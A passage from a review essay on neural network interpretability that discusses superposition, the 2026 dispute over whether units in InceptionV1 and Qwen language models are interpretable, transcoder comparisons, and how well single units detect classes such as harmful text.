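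DUNE also treats every unit separately, so subunits of different units can encode the same concept. If they do, one still has to score them as a group. The subunits are active on most inputs and often negative, which makes it harder to decide when one "fires".

### Why units might share conjunctions

For several years, the leading explanation of polysemantic units was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units because features share units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list.

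In the simplest case, the network stores two features in one number, h = x1 − x2, and reconstructs them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works when at most one feature is on. If both are on, h is 0 and the network loses both. Elhage and colleagues call such errors interference.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If five independent features are each on 1% of the time, an active feature occurs with at least one other about 4% of the time. If each is on half the time, this rises to 94%. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two numbers. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were often on, but stored more when they were rare.

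Superposition would be a serious problem for single-unit scores. Suppose ten units represent 120 conjunctions, each with its own set of three units. Each unit then fires for 36 conjunctions. If the conjunctions are equally common and occur one at a time, a unit's precision for any one of these 36 is 1/36, although a conjunction's three units together identify it without error. But if two conjunctions with no units in common occur together, six units fire, and these include all three units for 20 of the 120 conjunctions, 18 of which are absent.

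### The dispute over image classifiers

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for why almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable when researchers first studied it. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, kept the training data and model size the same, and judged 99–100% of the last layer's units easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. Smaller networks had broader units, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for different cars.

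Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a unit first detects one feature and gradually comes to detect related ones. One unit in a language model first detected the sound "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

The best-known polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article about his essay. Pointed fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate the unit, while round objects lower its activation.

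The same article describes a test in which Cammarata reduced an early layer from 480 units to ten and retrained the network. All ten units were readable but broader, and one combined ten detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition seems to predict jumbled units, so this is evidence against superposition in that layer. It is perhaps not strong evidence, because Elhage and colleagues found that only rare features shared units, and curves occur in almost every image.

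These findings describe what units encode, not how well they separate classes. J, K, L and M are all easy to describe, but none separates the classes alone. A unit that detects V shapes has a clear function, but cats, foxes and cars all activate it, so it should have low precision for any one of them. Even if nearly every unit in a classifier is readable, we may still have to score units in groups.

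### The dispute over language models

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, group a unit's activations by which earlier units cause them and which later units use them. Most units in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. They also replaced some units' activations with predictions based only on written descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73% as much of the damage from switching the units off as the best possible prediction would. They accept that some units are polysemantic.

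Most of a unit's influence came from the highest and lowest 3% of its activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a similar division when comparing units with the features of transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a layer using features that are rarely active. The units were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder over the full range. Researchers who look at different parts of the range can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same unit. AUC uses the full range, so it can be low even when a unit's strongest activations all come from one class.

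Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows program looked at what a unit adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A unit in these models always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, so its effect can be consistent even when its triggers seem unrelated, as with the unit that adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, although most of these units represented concepts related to the fact. The equivalent check in a classifier is to look at a unit's output weights for all the classes.

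Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to share space (superposition) in this stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the hidden units, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, single units are worth studying even though superposition exists elsewhere in the network.

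*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, describes two sceptics who question how far the Goodfire results go. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

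testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests testing patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, random words, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It reports no experiments, but the concern is reasonable, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found that about half of the units they studied in an image classifier got very different labels from two datasets.

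The group of units that separates two classes seems to get harder to find as models grow. In the Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai found that the number of units needed per token rose twentyfold with model size, from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also grew with size in the three other families of standard models, from 1.4-fold in Granite to sixfold in Qwen3. These counts cover everything the model needs to predict the next token, and separating two classes may take far fewer units.

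### Language model units as detectors

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether units in language models could detect harmful text. They chose units by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. The units generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some units therefore discriminate between classes well enough to be useful.

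A high score can also be misleading when the class is rare. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases and found a mean AUC of 0.988 over 1,500 phrases. But the text that most activated each chosen unit almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the most activating text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the phrases. An AUC of 0.988 means that about 1.2% of the comparison examples outrank a typical example of the phrase. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and the comparison examples are typical text, about 1,200 other tokens outrank each occurrence.

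The choice of comparison examples can also make a unit look selective. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of units, called experts. inneratom-ai found that an expert's units looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to that expert. In two such models, the units looked almost as selective when k-means clustering sorted the same tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.
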